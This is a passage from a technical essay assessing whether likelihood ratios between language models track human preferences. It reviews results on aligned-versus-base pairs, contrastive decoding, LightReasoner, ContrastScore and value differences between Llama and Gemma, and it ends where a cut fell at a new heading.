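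The correlation is therefore good evidence that the model with the higher Arena-Hard score belongs in the numerator. If the scores were unrelated to the ratio's accuracy, the better-scoring model would be the right numerator only about half the time, and the points would show no slope. But the correlation can't establish that a gap of 15 points is better than a gap of 5. Testing that would require analyzing only the 100 distinct pairs, each with the better-scoring model in the numerator.

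Even those 100 pairs are far from independent. The log-ratio of any two Llama checkpoints is the difference between their log-ratios to the Llama base model, so nine log-ratios determine the Llama grid, and ten determine the Mistral grid. One unusual checkpoint affects every pair in its row and column.

Some of the evidence on small gaps holds despite these objections. Five of the Mistral models (CPO, RRHF, ORPO, SLiC-HF and IPO) have Arena-Hard scores between 6.9 and 7.5, which makes ten real pairs with a gap of 0.6 points or less. If their ratios are noisy, as Xu and colleagues report for gaps near zero, that agrees with the derivation above. A pair's accuracy averaged over both orders is 50% by construction, so noise has to be judged by how far each pair's accuracy in one order is from 50%.

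### Where a wider gap gives lower accuracy

A more detailed comparison in the same paper doesn't fit the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues took three other models from the Mistral-7B family: the base model, an SFT model called OpenHermes-2.5 and a DPO model called Nous-Hermes-2. They scored each combination on RewardBench's four sections, one of which, Chat Hard, contains trick questions and other comparisons in which the worse response looks attractive.

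| Pair | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |

The base model scores 0 on Arena-Hard, the lowest possible score, so replacing the SFT model with it can't narrow the gap. Overall accuracy still fell by 5.3 points. (The four section scores for DPO over base average 72.6, so the printed 71.9 may be an error, but the ranking would be the same either way.) Nearly all of the loss was on safety, where accuracy fell by almost 20 points. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose by 5 points.

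By the same cancellation as in the telescoping sum, the log-ratio of DPO to base for every response is the log-ratio of DPO to SFT plus the log-ratio of SFT to base. The second term explains the loss of accuracy on safety, where the ratio of DPO to SFT was right 82.4% of the time and the ratio of SFT to base was little better than guessing. Adding a nearly random number to a good signal does little harm if the number is small, so the SFT-to-base term must often have been large. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, which changes many probabilities a lot, whereas DPO penalises the model for moving away from where it started. For example, if the DPO-to-SFT log-ratio is 4 higher for a refusal than for a harmful answer, but the SFT-to-base log-ratio is 9 lower, the combined log-ratio is 5 lower for the refusal.

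Both experiments used the same Mistral base model, but base denominators gave the best results in the iterated-DPO experiment and clearly worse results than the SFT denominator here. A developer advised to use a base or SFT denominator therefore still has to test which is better. A single number for the gap is also too coarse to predict the result, because what the gap consists of matters too. The SFT step helped with trick questions but hurt on safety.

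Meta's Instruct model is another exception. It has the highest Arena-Hard score in the Llama grid, so it has the widest gap with any denominator and should have been the best numerator. If supervised fine-tuning inflated its score, as Xu and colleagues suggest, the gap in Arena-Hard scores isn't a reliable guide for choosing a pair, and a developer would discover the exception only after the ratio had failed. Meta also trained this model separately from the other Llama checkpoints, so its ratio to them also reflects differences in training data.

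The Arena-Hard scores are also uncertain. The paper lists the same Mistral SFT checkpoint, zephyr-7b-sft-full, at 6.2 in its table for the iterated-DPO experiment and at 1.3 in its table for the main grid. This difference of 4.9 points is almost a third of the range of the whole Mistral family. The KTO model, at 5.6, is better aligned than the SFT model and belongs in the numerator if the SFT model's score is 1.3, but their order reverses if it is 6.2. The Llama SFT checkpoint has similar scores in the two tables, 3.1 and 3.3, so the problem may be limited to one measurement.

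### Changing the prompt instead of the models

The same two models can give a more or less accurate ratio depending on the instructions that come before the question. Xu and colleagues added text T(x) to the prompt for both models:

r(x, y) = log π_strong(y | T(x), x) − log π_weak(y | T(x), x)

T(x) defines a good answer and gives an example of a good reply and a bad one. For safety, the instructions are to refuse harmful requests, treat sensitive topics with empathy, and answer constructive questions and jokes normally. Mathematics and code have their own instructions, as do difficult chat questions. Another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, serves as a router, choosing the instructions for each question. It gives none for ordinary chat questions because the plain ratio already did well on them.

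With the router, the score for the likelihood ratio of the Nous-Hermes DPO model to the OpenHermes SFT model rose from 77.2% to 82.6% on RewardBench. The best trained reward model built on Mistral-7B scored 80.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, asked to judge the responses, scored 85.2%. When Xu and colleagues gave the DPO model the same instructions and asked it to judge the responses directly, it scored 50.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to pick the better answer when asked, even though comparing its probabilities with a weaker model's can show which answer is better.

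Matching instructions to subjects accounted for less of this gain than the method's design suggests. In the January 2025 revision, the single sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised the overall score from 77.2% to 80.1%. It raised reasoning accuracy from 73.8% to 87.8%, while the router reached 88.0%, so almost all of the improvement on reasoning was possible without instructions about mathematics or code. Instructions for mathematics and code also raised safety accuracy to 89.9%, close to the 91.0% with the safety instructions. Only Chat Hard clearly benefited from its own instructions, rising from 60.5% to 69.7%. Using the Chat Hard instructions for every question gave 83.5% overall, slightly more than the router.

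The single sentence may help because chat models saw similar text during tuning, so including it puts them in the state where their tuning has the most effect. That would fit the gain from such uninformative wording, but the researchers, who found the result surprising, didn't test this explanation.

They compared many wordings on RewardBench itself, which tends to favour instructions that happen to suit its questions. They acknowledge that small differences between examples could be noise or overfitting. A fairer test used safety instructions that a program had selected on a different dataset. With worked examples added, these instructions gave 81.8% overall, so most of the gain doesn't depend on selecting the wording on the test set.

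Two related experiments show that the instructions can't replace the difference between the models. In one, Xu and colleagues used a single model as both numerator and denominator and gave the instructions only to the numerator:

r(x, y) = log π(y | T(x)) − log π(y | x)

With safety instructions, this scored 82.3% on safety but only 50 to 58% on the other three sections, so the signal was mostly limited to what the instructions described. When both the DPO and SFT models received safety instructions, their ratio scored 91.0% on safety and 82.5% overall.

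The other experiment tried to remove the models' general differences in fluency. It took the ratio with the prompt and subtracted the ratio that the same response gets without any prompt:

r(x, y) = log(π_strong(y | T(x)) / π_weak(y | T(x))) − log(π_strong(y) / π_weak(y))

This subtraction removes the difference when one model assigns a higher probability to a certain kind of sentence in every context. That should help shrink the remainder, but the best of more than 20 prompts scored only 58%. This may be because much of what preference tuning teaches, such as a polite tone or a clear structure, also applies without a prompt, so the subtraction removed preference information along with the fluency.

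### Training Llama on the labels

Accuracy on RewardBench matters mainly if it leads to better training labels. To test whether it does, Xu and colleagues used the Mistral pairs to label responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained Llama on the resulting comparisons with SimPO. Llama wrote 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The response with the highest ratio became the preferred one, and a random response from the rest became the rejected one, after a filter for large differences in length. Every run used the same prompts and responses, so the runs differed only in their labels and their training settings, which were tuned separately for each run.

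| Source of labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Change in length of Arena-Hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.6 | – |
| SFT over base | 23.5 | 23.3 | 21.3 | −5% |
| SFT over base, router | 30.4 | 27.5 | 26.7 | +2% |
| DPO over SFT | 34.6 | 39.9 | 40.1 | −4% |
| DPO over SFT, safety instructions | 39.4 | 30.0 | 44.7 | +30% |
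| DPO over SFT, router | 37.4 | 40.7 | 46.1 | +8% |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 30.6 | 55.2 | 48.2 | −20% |

Without added instructions, labels from the ratio of SFT to base barely helped, although that ratio is right on 67% of RewardBench comparisons. The training comparisons were probably harder than RewardBench's, because all 32 responses came from one capable model and many must have been similar in quality. Labels from the ratio of DPO to SFT raised the Arena-Hard score by 12.3 points.

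Xu and colleagues take this contrast as further evidence for the hypothesis, because neither the SFT model nor the base model has had preference tuning and the gap between them is narrow. The router results make that explanation incomplete. With added instructions, the same two models produced labels that raised the Arena-Hard score to 30.4, although the training gap between them had not changed. Labels from ArmoRM, which was near the top of RewardBench at the time, gave about the same score. By this measure at least, a pair without preference tuning can provide useful labels if the prompt brings out the right difference between the models.

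In this experiment, two Mistral models scored responses by a Llama model, and the plain ratio of DPO to SFT raised the length-controlled win rate by 17 points. Chen and colleagues, whose results suggested that a ratio works best on a model's own writing, got a smaller gain when a Llama model labelled its own responses, though the starting models and training methods were different.

### Length

Longer answers alone aren't a plausible explanation for the gains from the plain ratio of DPO to SFT, though they could explain some of the other gains. With the plain ratio, Llama's answers on Arena-Hard became slightly shorter after training, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose by about the same amount with and without the correction for length.

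The additional gain from the instructions is much more doubtful. Compared with the plain ratio, the router raised Arena-Hard by another 2.8 points and the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate by 6.0, but Llama's Arena-Hard answers were 13% longer, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 0.8 points. Safety instructions led to the highest Arena-Hard score, 39.4, but the answers were 30% longer than the starting model's, and the length-controlled win rate was almost ten points lower than the plain ratio's. ArmoRM had the shortest answers, a modest Arena-Hard score and by far the highest length-controlled win rate, so which labels were best depends on whether the benchmark corrects for length.

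Xu and colleagues argue that the ratio itself reduces length bias, because the denominator serves as a baseline that corrects for length. In their example of one question with three responses, the average log-probability per token is highest for a long, incorrect response, the plain ratio is highest for a partly correct one, and the ratio with instructions is highest for the correct one. But the denominator corrects only for length effects that both models share, and Chen and colleagues' results with Zephyr showed that a strong preference for long responses can remain in the ratio.

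Length may also affect the main grid, because Arena-Hard scores define the gap there. If tuning makes one model write longer answers than another, a judge may give that model a higher Arena-Hard score, and the likelihood ratio between the two will tend to favour longer responses. The ratio will be accurate in comparisons where the better response is also the longer one. Gap and accuracy would then rise together partly because both reflect length.

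In Xu and colleagues' tables, the order of the models changes with the benchmark. Among the eleven Mistral checkpoints, KTO is ninth on Arena-Hard but fifth on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO, the method designed to limit length, is slightly behind DPO on Arena-Hard and ahead of it on AlpacaEval. These differences could have causes other than length, since the two benchmarks also use different questions. To measure how much of the pattern depends on length, one could repeat the grid using AlpacaEval scores for the gap and RewardBench comparisons in which both responses are about equally long.

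### Harder comparisons and newer models

All the models in the grid have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the pattern holds for larger models or current tuning methods. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder test with new questions from people, and models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original RewardBench. The ratio's 82.6% on the original therefore probably overestimates its accuracy on difficult comparisons. The order of the pairs might not change, though, because a harder test could lower every pair's accuracy by a similar amount.

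*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) comes close to testing the strong-over-weak hypothesis on a newer model family. It covers base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scores 5,120 RewardBench comparisons by average log-probability per token. Each score comes from a single model, so it measures how well that model's own likelihood agrees with human preferences, not how well a likelihood ratio does. Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities from the instruction-tuned model's at each size could test the hypothesis, and would also show whether the most informative denominator changes as models grow.

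## A large model against a small one

The models in the 221 pairs were all about the same size, so they can't show what a difference in size does. The likelihood ratio of a large base model to a small one can track human preferences only if the larger model's advantage is greatest on the kind of text people prefer.

There is some reason to expect the likelihood ratio between a large model and a small one to track human preferences. A model's training loss on a text is its average negative log-probability per token, so the log-likelihood ratio per token is how much lower the loss is for the large model than for the small one. *ScalingFilter* (2024) uses this difference to pick training documents, on the theory that extra parameters reduce the loss faster on high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and books, than on unfiltered web pages. But a document can be useful for training without resembling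 a good answer to a question.

### Contrastive decoding

The best-known use of a size-only ratio is a method for generating text. A model that always picks the most likely next token soon repeats itself. When GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, generated text this way, about 71% of four-token sequences in its output were repeats. Random sampling avoids this but tends to drift off topic. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) found that high-quality text usually has a log-probability near the average for text from the model, well below the maximum. The strong model's likelihood alone is therefore a poor measure of quality.

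Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models repeat themselves and wander off topic even more than large ones. They call the numerator model the expert and the denominator model the amateur, and score each possible next token by

log p_expert(token | text so far) − log p_amateur(token | text so far)

This is the log-likelihood ratio for one token. Suppose a model is continuing a short biography of Barack Obama that has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. In the table below, the probabilities for "NetMessage" and the expert's probability for "1961" come from Li and colleagues' example, and the rest are invented.

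| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| Honolulu | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.4 |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| NetMessage | 0.000000003 | 0.00000000000008 | 10.6 |

The ratio is rightly higher for "1961", his year of birth, than for another mention of Hawaii. But it is far higher still for "NetMessage", a nonsense token to which the expert assigns a probability of three in a billion, only because the amateur's probability is even smaller.

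The opposite error occurs when a token is easy to predict. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero, and many bad continuations score higher.

Li and colleagues fix both problems with a plausibility constraint. A token stays in the running only if

p_expert(token) ≥ α · max p_expert

where the maximum is over all possible next tokens and α is 0.1. In the table, the threshold is 0.04, which removes "NetMessage" and keeps the other three. After "unic", only "orn" is left, so its low score doesn't matter. The method then ranks the remaining tokens by their ratio. It keeps the five partial continuations with the highest totals and repeats the process for 256 tokens.

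The method depends heavily on this constraint. Li and colleagues measured quality with MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with human-written ones and gives a score near 1 when the two are similar. For GPT-2 XL with the smallest GPT-2 as the amateur, removing the constraint lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.01.

The constraint doesn't work for scoring finished responses, because a single implausible token would give a response a score of minus infinity, however good the rest was. Without the constraint, a token like "NetMessage" adds 10.6 to the total, more than twice the lead that decided the earlier worked example. Responses written by other models or by people will contain some tokens to which both models assign very low probability, so a size-only ratio needs another way to limit their effect.

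### What people judged

Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling, a standard form of random sampling that drops the least likely tokens. On Wikipedia prompts with GPT-2 XL, the workers found contrastive decoding's continuation more coherent 71% of the time and nucleus sampling's 20%. Fluency results were closer, and on stories with GPT-2 XL, the workers rated nucleus sampling more fluent by 49% to 40%.

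These human preferences compare two ways of generating text. Contrastive decoding, unlike nucleus sampling, also searches for the best-scoring text. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores instead of searching, using GPT-2 XL, workers found the output less coherent. Nobody computed the ratios for two existing texts and checked whether people preferred the one with the higher ratio.

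An appendix to the paper gets closer to such a test. It gives average scores per token for three kinds of continuation of Wikipedia passages.

| Continuation | Expert's log-probability | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Sampled | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Human-written | −3.20 | 0.62 |

The expert's likelihood ranks the repetitive text first and the human text last, and the ratio reverses the order. However, most of the ratio's success comes from giving the repetitive text a low score. Its average is only 0.03 higher for human text than for sampled text, and a difference this small doesn't show how often the ratio would get an individual comparison right. Detecting heavy repetition would also rarely help in choosing between two answers from a modern chat model, because they rarely differ in that way.

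Li and colleagues also show that the ratio measures how easily one could tell that a text came from the expert rather than the amateur. If both were equally likely beforehand to have written it, a log-likelihood ratio of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of the expert. Good writing can raise the ratio, but so can an obscure surname that only the expert has learned, which readers may not care about.

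### The small model has to share the large model's faults

Li and colleagues tried every combination of expert and amateur size within the GPT-2 family and within Meta's OPT family. When the expert and amateur were the same model, there was no contrast between them and the text was highly repetitive. Text quality was also poor when the amateur was larger than the expert. Quality generally improved as the gap in size grew, and it was best with the largest expert and the smallest amateur.

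The amateur also differed from the expert in ways unrelated to size. It received only the last token of the prompt, and in the GPT-2 experiments Li and colleagues set its temperature to 0.5, which makes a model's most likely tokens more likely. Giving the amateur the whole prompt made the generated text only slightly less coherent and fluent, so the difference in size probably mattered most.

Widening the gap stops helping when the amateur is too weak. Li and colleagues tried a trigram model as the amateur, which predicts each token from the two before it using counts of three-token sequences. MAUVE fell to 0.73, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for their main GPT-2 results and 0.87 to 0.91 for plain nucleus sampling. They concluded that a trigram model makes too many errors of its own to expose the expert's.

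Each time a phrase recurs, a neural language model assigns a higher probability to it recurring again. This happens in both the expert and a small neural amateur, so subtracting the amateur's log-probability cancels most of the increase in the expert's. A trigram model gives the tenth repetition the same probability as the first, so with a trigram amateur the ratio rises with each repetition.

In the extreme case, the amateur gives every token the same probability. Subtracting its log-probabilities then lowers every token's score by the same amount, so the method chooses whatever is most likely under the expert. On Wikipedia text, picking GPT-2 XL's most likely token each time scored 0.05 on MAUVE.

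So a useful amateur resembles the expert enough to share its faults, and is weak enough that its disadvantage is small on faulty text and large on good text. In the table of continuations, the expert's per-token advantage over the amateur was three times as large on human text as on repetitive text. In the earlier inequality, a fault found only in the amateur adds to the remainder, while a shared fault does not.

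This also explains why a small summarisation model made a poor amateur for a larger one. When Li and colleagues tried this pairing, the summaries matched the reference summaries less well than with no amateur. The likeliest summaries under both models are already good, so subtracting the amateur's log-likelihood penalises good text.

### Skill and parameter count

Li and colleagues varied size, which usually changes skill as well. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two. They used LLaMA base models, so there was no alignment gap in the usual sense. They also kept more of the expert's own likelihood in the score:

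p(token) ∝ p_expert(token) · (p_expert(token) / p_amateur(token))^w

With w = 0, this is the expert alone, and the ratio has more influence as w grows. O'Brien and Lewis mostly used w = 0.5, along with the plausibility constraint. They paired a 65-billion-parameter expert with several different amateurs and tested the pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Amateur | Problems solved |
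|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, 10% of the way through training | 57.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, 23% of the way through training | 56.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, fully trained | 49.9% |

Of the three 7-billion-parameter amateurs, the half-trained ones helped and the fully trained one did slight harm, so the amateur's skill mattered more than its parameter count. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) makes its amateur from the expert instead of using a smaller model, by switching off parts of the network at random (dropout). It did better than ordinary contrastive decoding on two reasoning tasks, but it also changed the prompts, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement.

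The weight on the ratio had to stay small. With w = 0.25 the 65-billion-parameter model solved 57.7% of the problems, but with w = 1 it solved only 44.6%, well below the expert alone. Scoring responses with the ratio alone corresponds to a very large w, so it may also work poorly.

O'Brien and Lewis also used the combined score to rank the given answers to multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to choosing between two responses. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% with w = 1. Accuracy on most other tasks barely changed. The average over eight tasks rose from 72.4% to about 73.5% with w = 0.5 (the paper prints 74.9%, but its scores for the individual tasks don't average to that). Even at w = 1, the score is the expert's log-probability plus the log-likelihood ratio, so these gains come from a mixture of the two.

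Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell slightly, from 72.2% to 69.9%. This makes sense if the small model also gives many of the correct answers a high probability, because the ratio then favors those answers only weakly. The ratio would then differ from human preferences, since people comparing two responses value a correct fact whether or not a small model could easily learn it.

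### LightReasoner

*LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns the contrast between expert and amateur into training data for the expert, so the model being trained is also the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The expert generates the first 128 tokens of a solution to a GSM8K problem. At each token, the method computes the KL divergence of the expert's predictions from the amateur's. It keeps only the tokens where the divergence exceeds 0.4, about a fifth of the total. These tend to be calculations and logical transitions, while the two models make nearly the same predictions on routine words.

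For each step it keeps, the method applies a plausibility constraint with α = 0.2 and rescales the remaining tokens' likelihood ratios to add up to one. It then trains the expert to match the resulting distribution. With the invented probabilities from the Obama example, the target for "1961" would be 87%, up from the expert's original 10%. None of this requires the correct answer to the problem.

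Most of the improvement came from the contrast between expert and amateur, rather than from the step selection that the paper emphasises. Training with both raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 41.2% to 54.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on every step instead of the selected ones gave 53.8%. Keeping the selection but training on the expert's own predictions, without the amateur, gave 44.8%.

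Wang, Chen and colleagues paired the same expert with different amateurs to see which amateurs work. They defined the expertise gap as the expert's GSM8K score before training minus the amateur's score. The last two columns of the table below show the expert's average score on five benchmarks after training and how much training changed that average.

| Expert | Amateur | Expertise gap | Average | Change |
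|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 38.2 | 68.1 | +15.4 |
| Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 64.1 | +11.4 |
| Math-1.5B | Math-1.5B-Instruct | −42.3 | 53.2 | +0.5 |
| Math-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.2 | 70.8 | +6.9 |
| Math-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.1 | 70.2 | +6.3 |
| Math-7B | Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 60.9 | −3.0 |
| Math-7B | Math-1.5B-Instruct | −27.3 | 63.3 | −0.6 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that domain expertise matters more than parameter count. Two results support this well. Math-1.5B gained 11.4 points with an amateur of the same size that lacked the mathematical training, while Math-7B lost 3 points with an amateur less than a quarter of its size that had the same kind of training. O'Brien and Lewis's results with half-trained amateurs also support this conclusion.

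The claim that the benefit grows with the gap is less well supported. An amateur 15 points worse than the expert did more harm than one 27 points better. No pair had a gap close to zero or between 15 and 35 points, so the table can't show where the benefit begins. Both amateurs that were better than their expert are instruction-tuned, which changes much more than their mathematical skill. Size may also matter, because Math-1.5B scored 4 points higher with the half-billion-parameter amateur than with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, although their gaps were nearly equal.

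The gap is hard to measure. Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 84.8% of GSM8K problems with one prompt and 56.5% with another, so a change of wording can move the gap by 28 points. The untrained Math-1.5B often repeated fragments of the question when asked to reason step by step. Some of its improvement may therefore come from no longer repeating the question rather than from reasoning better. Contrastive decoding was designed to remove this same fault.

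Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that differences between related models mostly reflect expertise, and that the rest is noise that averages out over many training examples. This may be true of training, but scoring a single pair of responses involves no averaging over examples, and some differences between models are systematic anyway, like Llama's preference for "freedom" over "love". Wang, Chen and colleagues also treat the expert as the amateur plus extra training. Among the pairs that worked, this is literally true only of Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

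### Tests against human ratings

Better mathematics should help a likelihood ratio on RewardBench's reasoning problems, but it has little bearing on whether an answer is tactful or pleasant to read. *MAUVE* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.952 between its metric and human judgements of how human-like text is. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) explains that this correlation is between rankings of whole systems, each a model combined with a way of generating text, so it doesn't show which of two responses to one prompt people would choose.

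*ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a size-only ratio as a scoring rule. It used pairs of instruction-tuned models of different sizes to score summaries of news articles, and correlated the scores with human ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the average of the four correlations.

| Pair | Large model's likelihood alone | Ratio | ContrastScore |
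|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over 1B | 0.458 | 0.404 | 0.474 |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 0.457 | 0.408 | 0.497 |
| Llama 8B over 3B | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3B over 0.5B | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B over 0.5B | 0.442 | 0.430 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B over 3B | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.470 |

The ratio was informative, but it never did better than the large model's likelihood alone. With the largest model in each family as the expert, widening the gap by using the smaller of the two amateurs lowered the correlation by 0.021 for Llama and 0.005 for Qwen. This is the opposite of the trend in Li and colleagues' grid, though the differences are small.

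Wang, Larionov and colleagues attribute the problem to dividing the two models' probabilities. The log-likelihood ratio is zero whether both models give a token a probability of 0.9 or both give it 0.1, so it doesn't distinguish a token that is likely under both models from one that is unlikely under both. Their alternative, ContrastScore, adds up log |p_expert − 0.1 · p_amateur| over the tokens, which gives the first token −0.2 and the second −2.4. Because the amateur's weight is only 0.1, the score is mostly the expert's likelihood with a small correction.

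The correction sometimes moves scores in the opposite direction from the ratio. In one example, two English translations of a Chinese question about where to find a product's anti-counterfeiting mark differed only in the last word, which was "logo" in one and "product" in the other. Human raters preferred "logo". The expert gave it a probability of 0.0005 and the amateur gave it 0.066. Its log-likelihood ratio is about −5, while that of "product" is about 3.9, so the plain ratio ranks "product" far above "logo". ContrastScore ranks them correctly only because taking the absolute value gives "logo" credit for the amateur's higher probability. Its success is therefore not evidence that subtracting a small model's log-probability picks out what people like.

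This was an unfavourable test for the ratio in some respects. Li and colleagues had already found that a small amateur does harm in summarisation. Wang, Larionov and colleagues used temperatures of 1.5 for the expert and 0.5 for the amateur, which give the amateur's log-probabilities extra weight. If they applied these settings to the ratio too, it wasn't quite the plain log-likelihood ratio. Ratings of news summaries may also be a poor guide to preferences between chat answers.

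A direct test would take little extra work because the Pairwise Reference Alignment experiment already scored RewardBench comparisons with Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes. Subtracting the 0.5-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities from the 7-billion-parameter model's would show how often a capability gap alone is enough to identify the preferred response. Repeating this with the sizes in between would show whether a wider gap helps.

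## Pairs with different training data or ancestry

In most of the pairs so far, both models came from the same family, so they shared a tokeniser, much of their pretraining data and often a common ancestor. Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's therefore cancels much that is unrelated to preference. Much less cancels when the models come from different developers, and the unrelated differences that remain can easily outweigh the preference term.

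### Tokenisers, templates and formatting

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and unrelated models usually split it differently. Suppose one model treats "freedom" as a single token with a log-probability of −2.0, while another splits it into "free" (−1.5) and "dom" (−0.4). The totals, −2.0 and −1.9, are nearly equal, so the ratio for the whole word is still meaningful. The averages per token, −2.0 and −0.95, differ widely only because of the split. Any method that computes a ratio at each token therefore needs tokens that both models use.

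This can exclude a lot of text. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama's and Gemma's probabilities for 162 nouns, only 82 were single tokens in both vocabularies. Matching tokens was easier for Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model on feedback from Xiaomi's MiMo in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, because the two tokenisers share 151,665 tokens and differ only in a few special ones. The researchers still had to block every other token, rescale each model's probabilities over the shared ones and re-encode each prompt for MiMo. Each chat model also needs the prompt in its own format, because the markers expected around a question vary between model families.

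Formatting habits are harder to remove. Suppose Gemma starts a one-word answer with bold asterisks 60% of the time and Llama 0.1% of the time. The log-likelihood ratio of Llama to Gemma is then about −6.4 for any answer in bold, before the answer itself is counted. That is larger than the lead of 4 that decided the first worked example. The asterisks that scored lowest in Christian and colleagues' comparison probably reflect a similar habit, found mainly in one checkpoint. Their weighted score was −0.51 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, −0.007 with the 9-billion one and −0.001 with the 27-billion one. The score for "Love" instead moved further from zero, from −0.39 to −0.62 and −0.64. Changing the checkpoint can therefore remove a formatting difference without removing a difference in values.

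Style also matters within a model family. Fang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write 8,192 solutions to mathematics problems and compared its probabilities with those of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The log-ratio had an average size of 1.23 on style tokens, such as linking phrases and Markdown, and 0.35 on mathematical tokens, so each style token had 3.5 times as much influence. But there were only about 0.6 million style tokens, compared with 4.7 million mathematical ones, so mathematics still contributed roughly twice as much in total.

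### Weighting the ratio by probability

Christian and colleagues call their weighted score, which keeps junk tokens from dominating the comparison, the mixture-weighted log-ratio. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the score is

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

A junk token with p at one in a trillion and q at one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is about 0.000000003. A plausible answer with p at 0.1 and q at 0.5 has a log-ratio of only 1.6, but its weighted score is 0.48. The weighted score is large only if at least one of the models would often produce the token.

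To check that the weighting finds real differences, Christian and colleagues gave a copy of Gemma a known bias. They trained it on 360 examples in which the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" was one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this copy with the original, using prompts in the same format as the training examples, the weighted score put all ten words in its top ten, and the plain log-ratio did not. Weighting by the altered model's probability alone worked equally well. They chose a mixture of both models' probabilities because swapping the models then only reverses the ranking.

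The weighting is designed for single tokens and would do badly on whole responses. In the first worked example, the plain ratio ranked response A above response B, by 6 to 2. But B's average probability under the two models is about 170 times A's, so B's weighted score is about 56 times as high. This happens because the weighting brings back the raw likelihood, which the denominator was meant to remove. Applying the weighting token by token would reduce this problem, though nobody has tested that against human preferences.

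### Agency and communion

"Freedom" and "love" are examples of a wider difference. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship"). Christian and colleagues asked for the best or worst thing in 54 wordings. When asked for the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The same differences appeared in the pretrained versions of both models, so instruction tuning can't be their only source.

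They also appeared in ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency. Both groups therefore rated communion words highly but differed on agency words.

This is a problem for using the likelihood ratio to measure preference, because the ratio cancels whatever the two models agree on. If Llama and Gemma have both learned that people value love and friendship, most of that knowledge cancels, and the ratio mainly reflects how the models' values differ, which need not match which response people would choose. Which model belongs in the numerator is also unclear. Arena-Hard scores were a guide in the 221-pair grid, but there is no comparable reason to prefer freedom over love, and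 people may want more emphasis on freedom in career advice and more on love in advice about a family quarrel.

The difference is also hard to remove by training. Christian and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Gemma 2 2B, with the same settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap between their rankings of agency and communion words narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 training steps, then persisted for the remaining 5,600. They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More comparisons reduced the gap, but the two models became close only with about 100,000.

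Even that wasn't enough for every family. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both others after more than 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another research group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved its biases too. The experiments covered only two dimensions of value, and others could need more or less data. But if tens of thousands of human judgements don't remove all of the difference, a likelihood ratio formed without any judgements will contain the whole difference.

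### A teacher's likelihood ratio as a reward

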